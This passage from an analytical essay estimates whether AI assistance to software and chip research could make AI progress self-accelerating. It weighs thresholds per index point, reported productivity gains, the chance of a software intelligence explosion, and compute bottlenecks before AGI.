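The first number is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last number is about 6.5, based on how index scores rise with training compute. Each additional index point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

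The best available estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the 15% threshold over the same range would have taken more than a ninefold gain.

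Even the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and note that labour is only one part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% a point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The paper concludes that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but could become so in the near future.

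The calculation covers only software research, and the paper leaves modeling hardware research as a separate sector to future work. It also leaves out the loop in which better AI earns money to buy more chips, because that loop is slower.

The same condition gives a much lower threshold for chips. If r is 5.2 and computing power raises the index as much as better algorithms do, AI would need to raise chip research input by only about 3% per index point, or about 60% over 16 points. With *GATE*'s r of 1.8, the threshold would be about 9% per point. These low thresholds suggest that chip research could become self-accelerating with much weaker AI help than software research needs. Meeting them would not cause a sudden takeoff, because every round of improvement would still have to pass through the chip factories.

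A search found no measurement of how much AI has raised the output of chip research as a whole, so it is unknown whether the industry is near this threshold. Reports of faster work on one step would not settle the question. On romeo's figures, doubling the pace of design progress would raise growth in performance per chip area from about 1.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year. Doubling the pace of manufacturing progress would raise it to 1.7-fold, but that work depends on laboratories and test production, which AI has more trouble replacing.

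### A takeoff driven by software

Takeoff could also happen through software improvements before any of this affected chips. AI systems that do AI research would produce better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a 60% chance that this feedback loop would compress more than three years of AI progress at the current rate into one year, if AI can fully automate AI research.

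In that case, a ceiling on hardware research would hardly change the date of AGI. Suppose better software covered the whole 10,000-fold gap between 20% and 100% automation in a year. At recent rates, new chips would improve by about 30% to 50% per dollar that year, less than a fifth of one of the gap's four orders of magnitude. The new chips would also be only part of the world's stock of chips. Better chips from earlier years would still help, since the explosion would run on them. But by the earlier calculations, research spending would probably be around 0.2% of world output when takeoff began, well below either of Davidson's ceilings.

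The ceiling would matter more afterwards. Algorithms can't become more efficient for ever, and once software improvements slowed down, further growth in effective compute would have to come from more or better chips. The rate of chip improvement would then depend partly on how many laboratories and test factories the world was willing to pay for.

Software might also run into a shortage of computing power before AGI. AI researchers need chips for experiments, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses evidence that many past improvements in algorithms worked best in very large training runs. It gives an extreme example:

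capabilities = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing, while ten times more training compute makes capabilities 100 times greater. If real AI worked anything like this, a software explosion would stall until developers had more or better chips.

Another possible explanation for the evidence is that developers found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected them to keep growing. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for different algorithms, and might find plenty that work without more compute. If they didn't, takeoff would have to wait for more compute, and a low enough limit on chip research could delay AGI after all.
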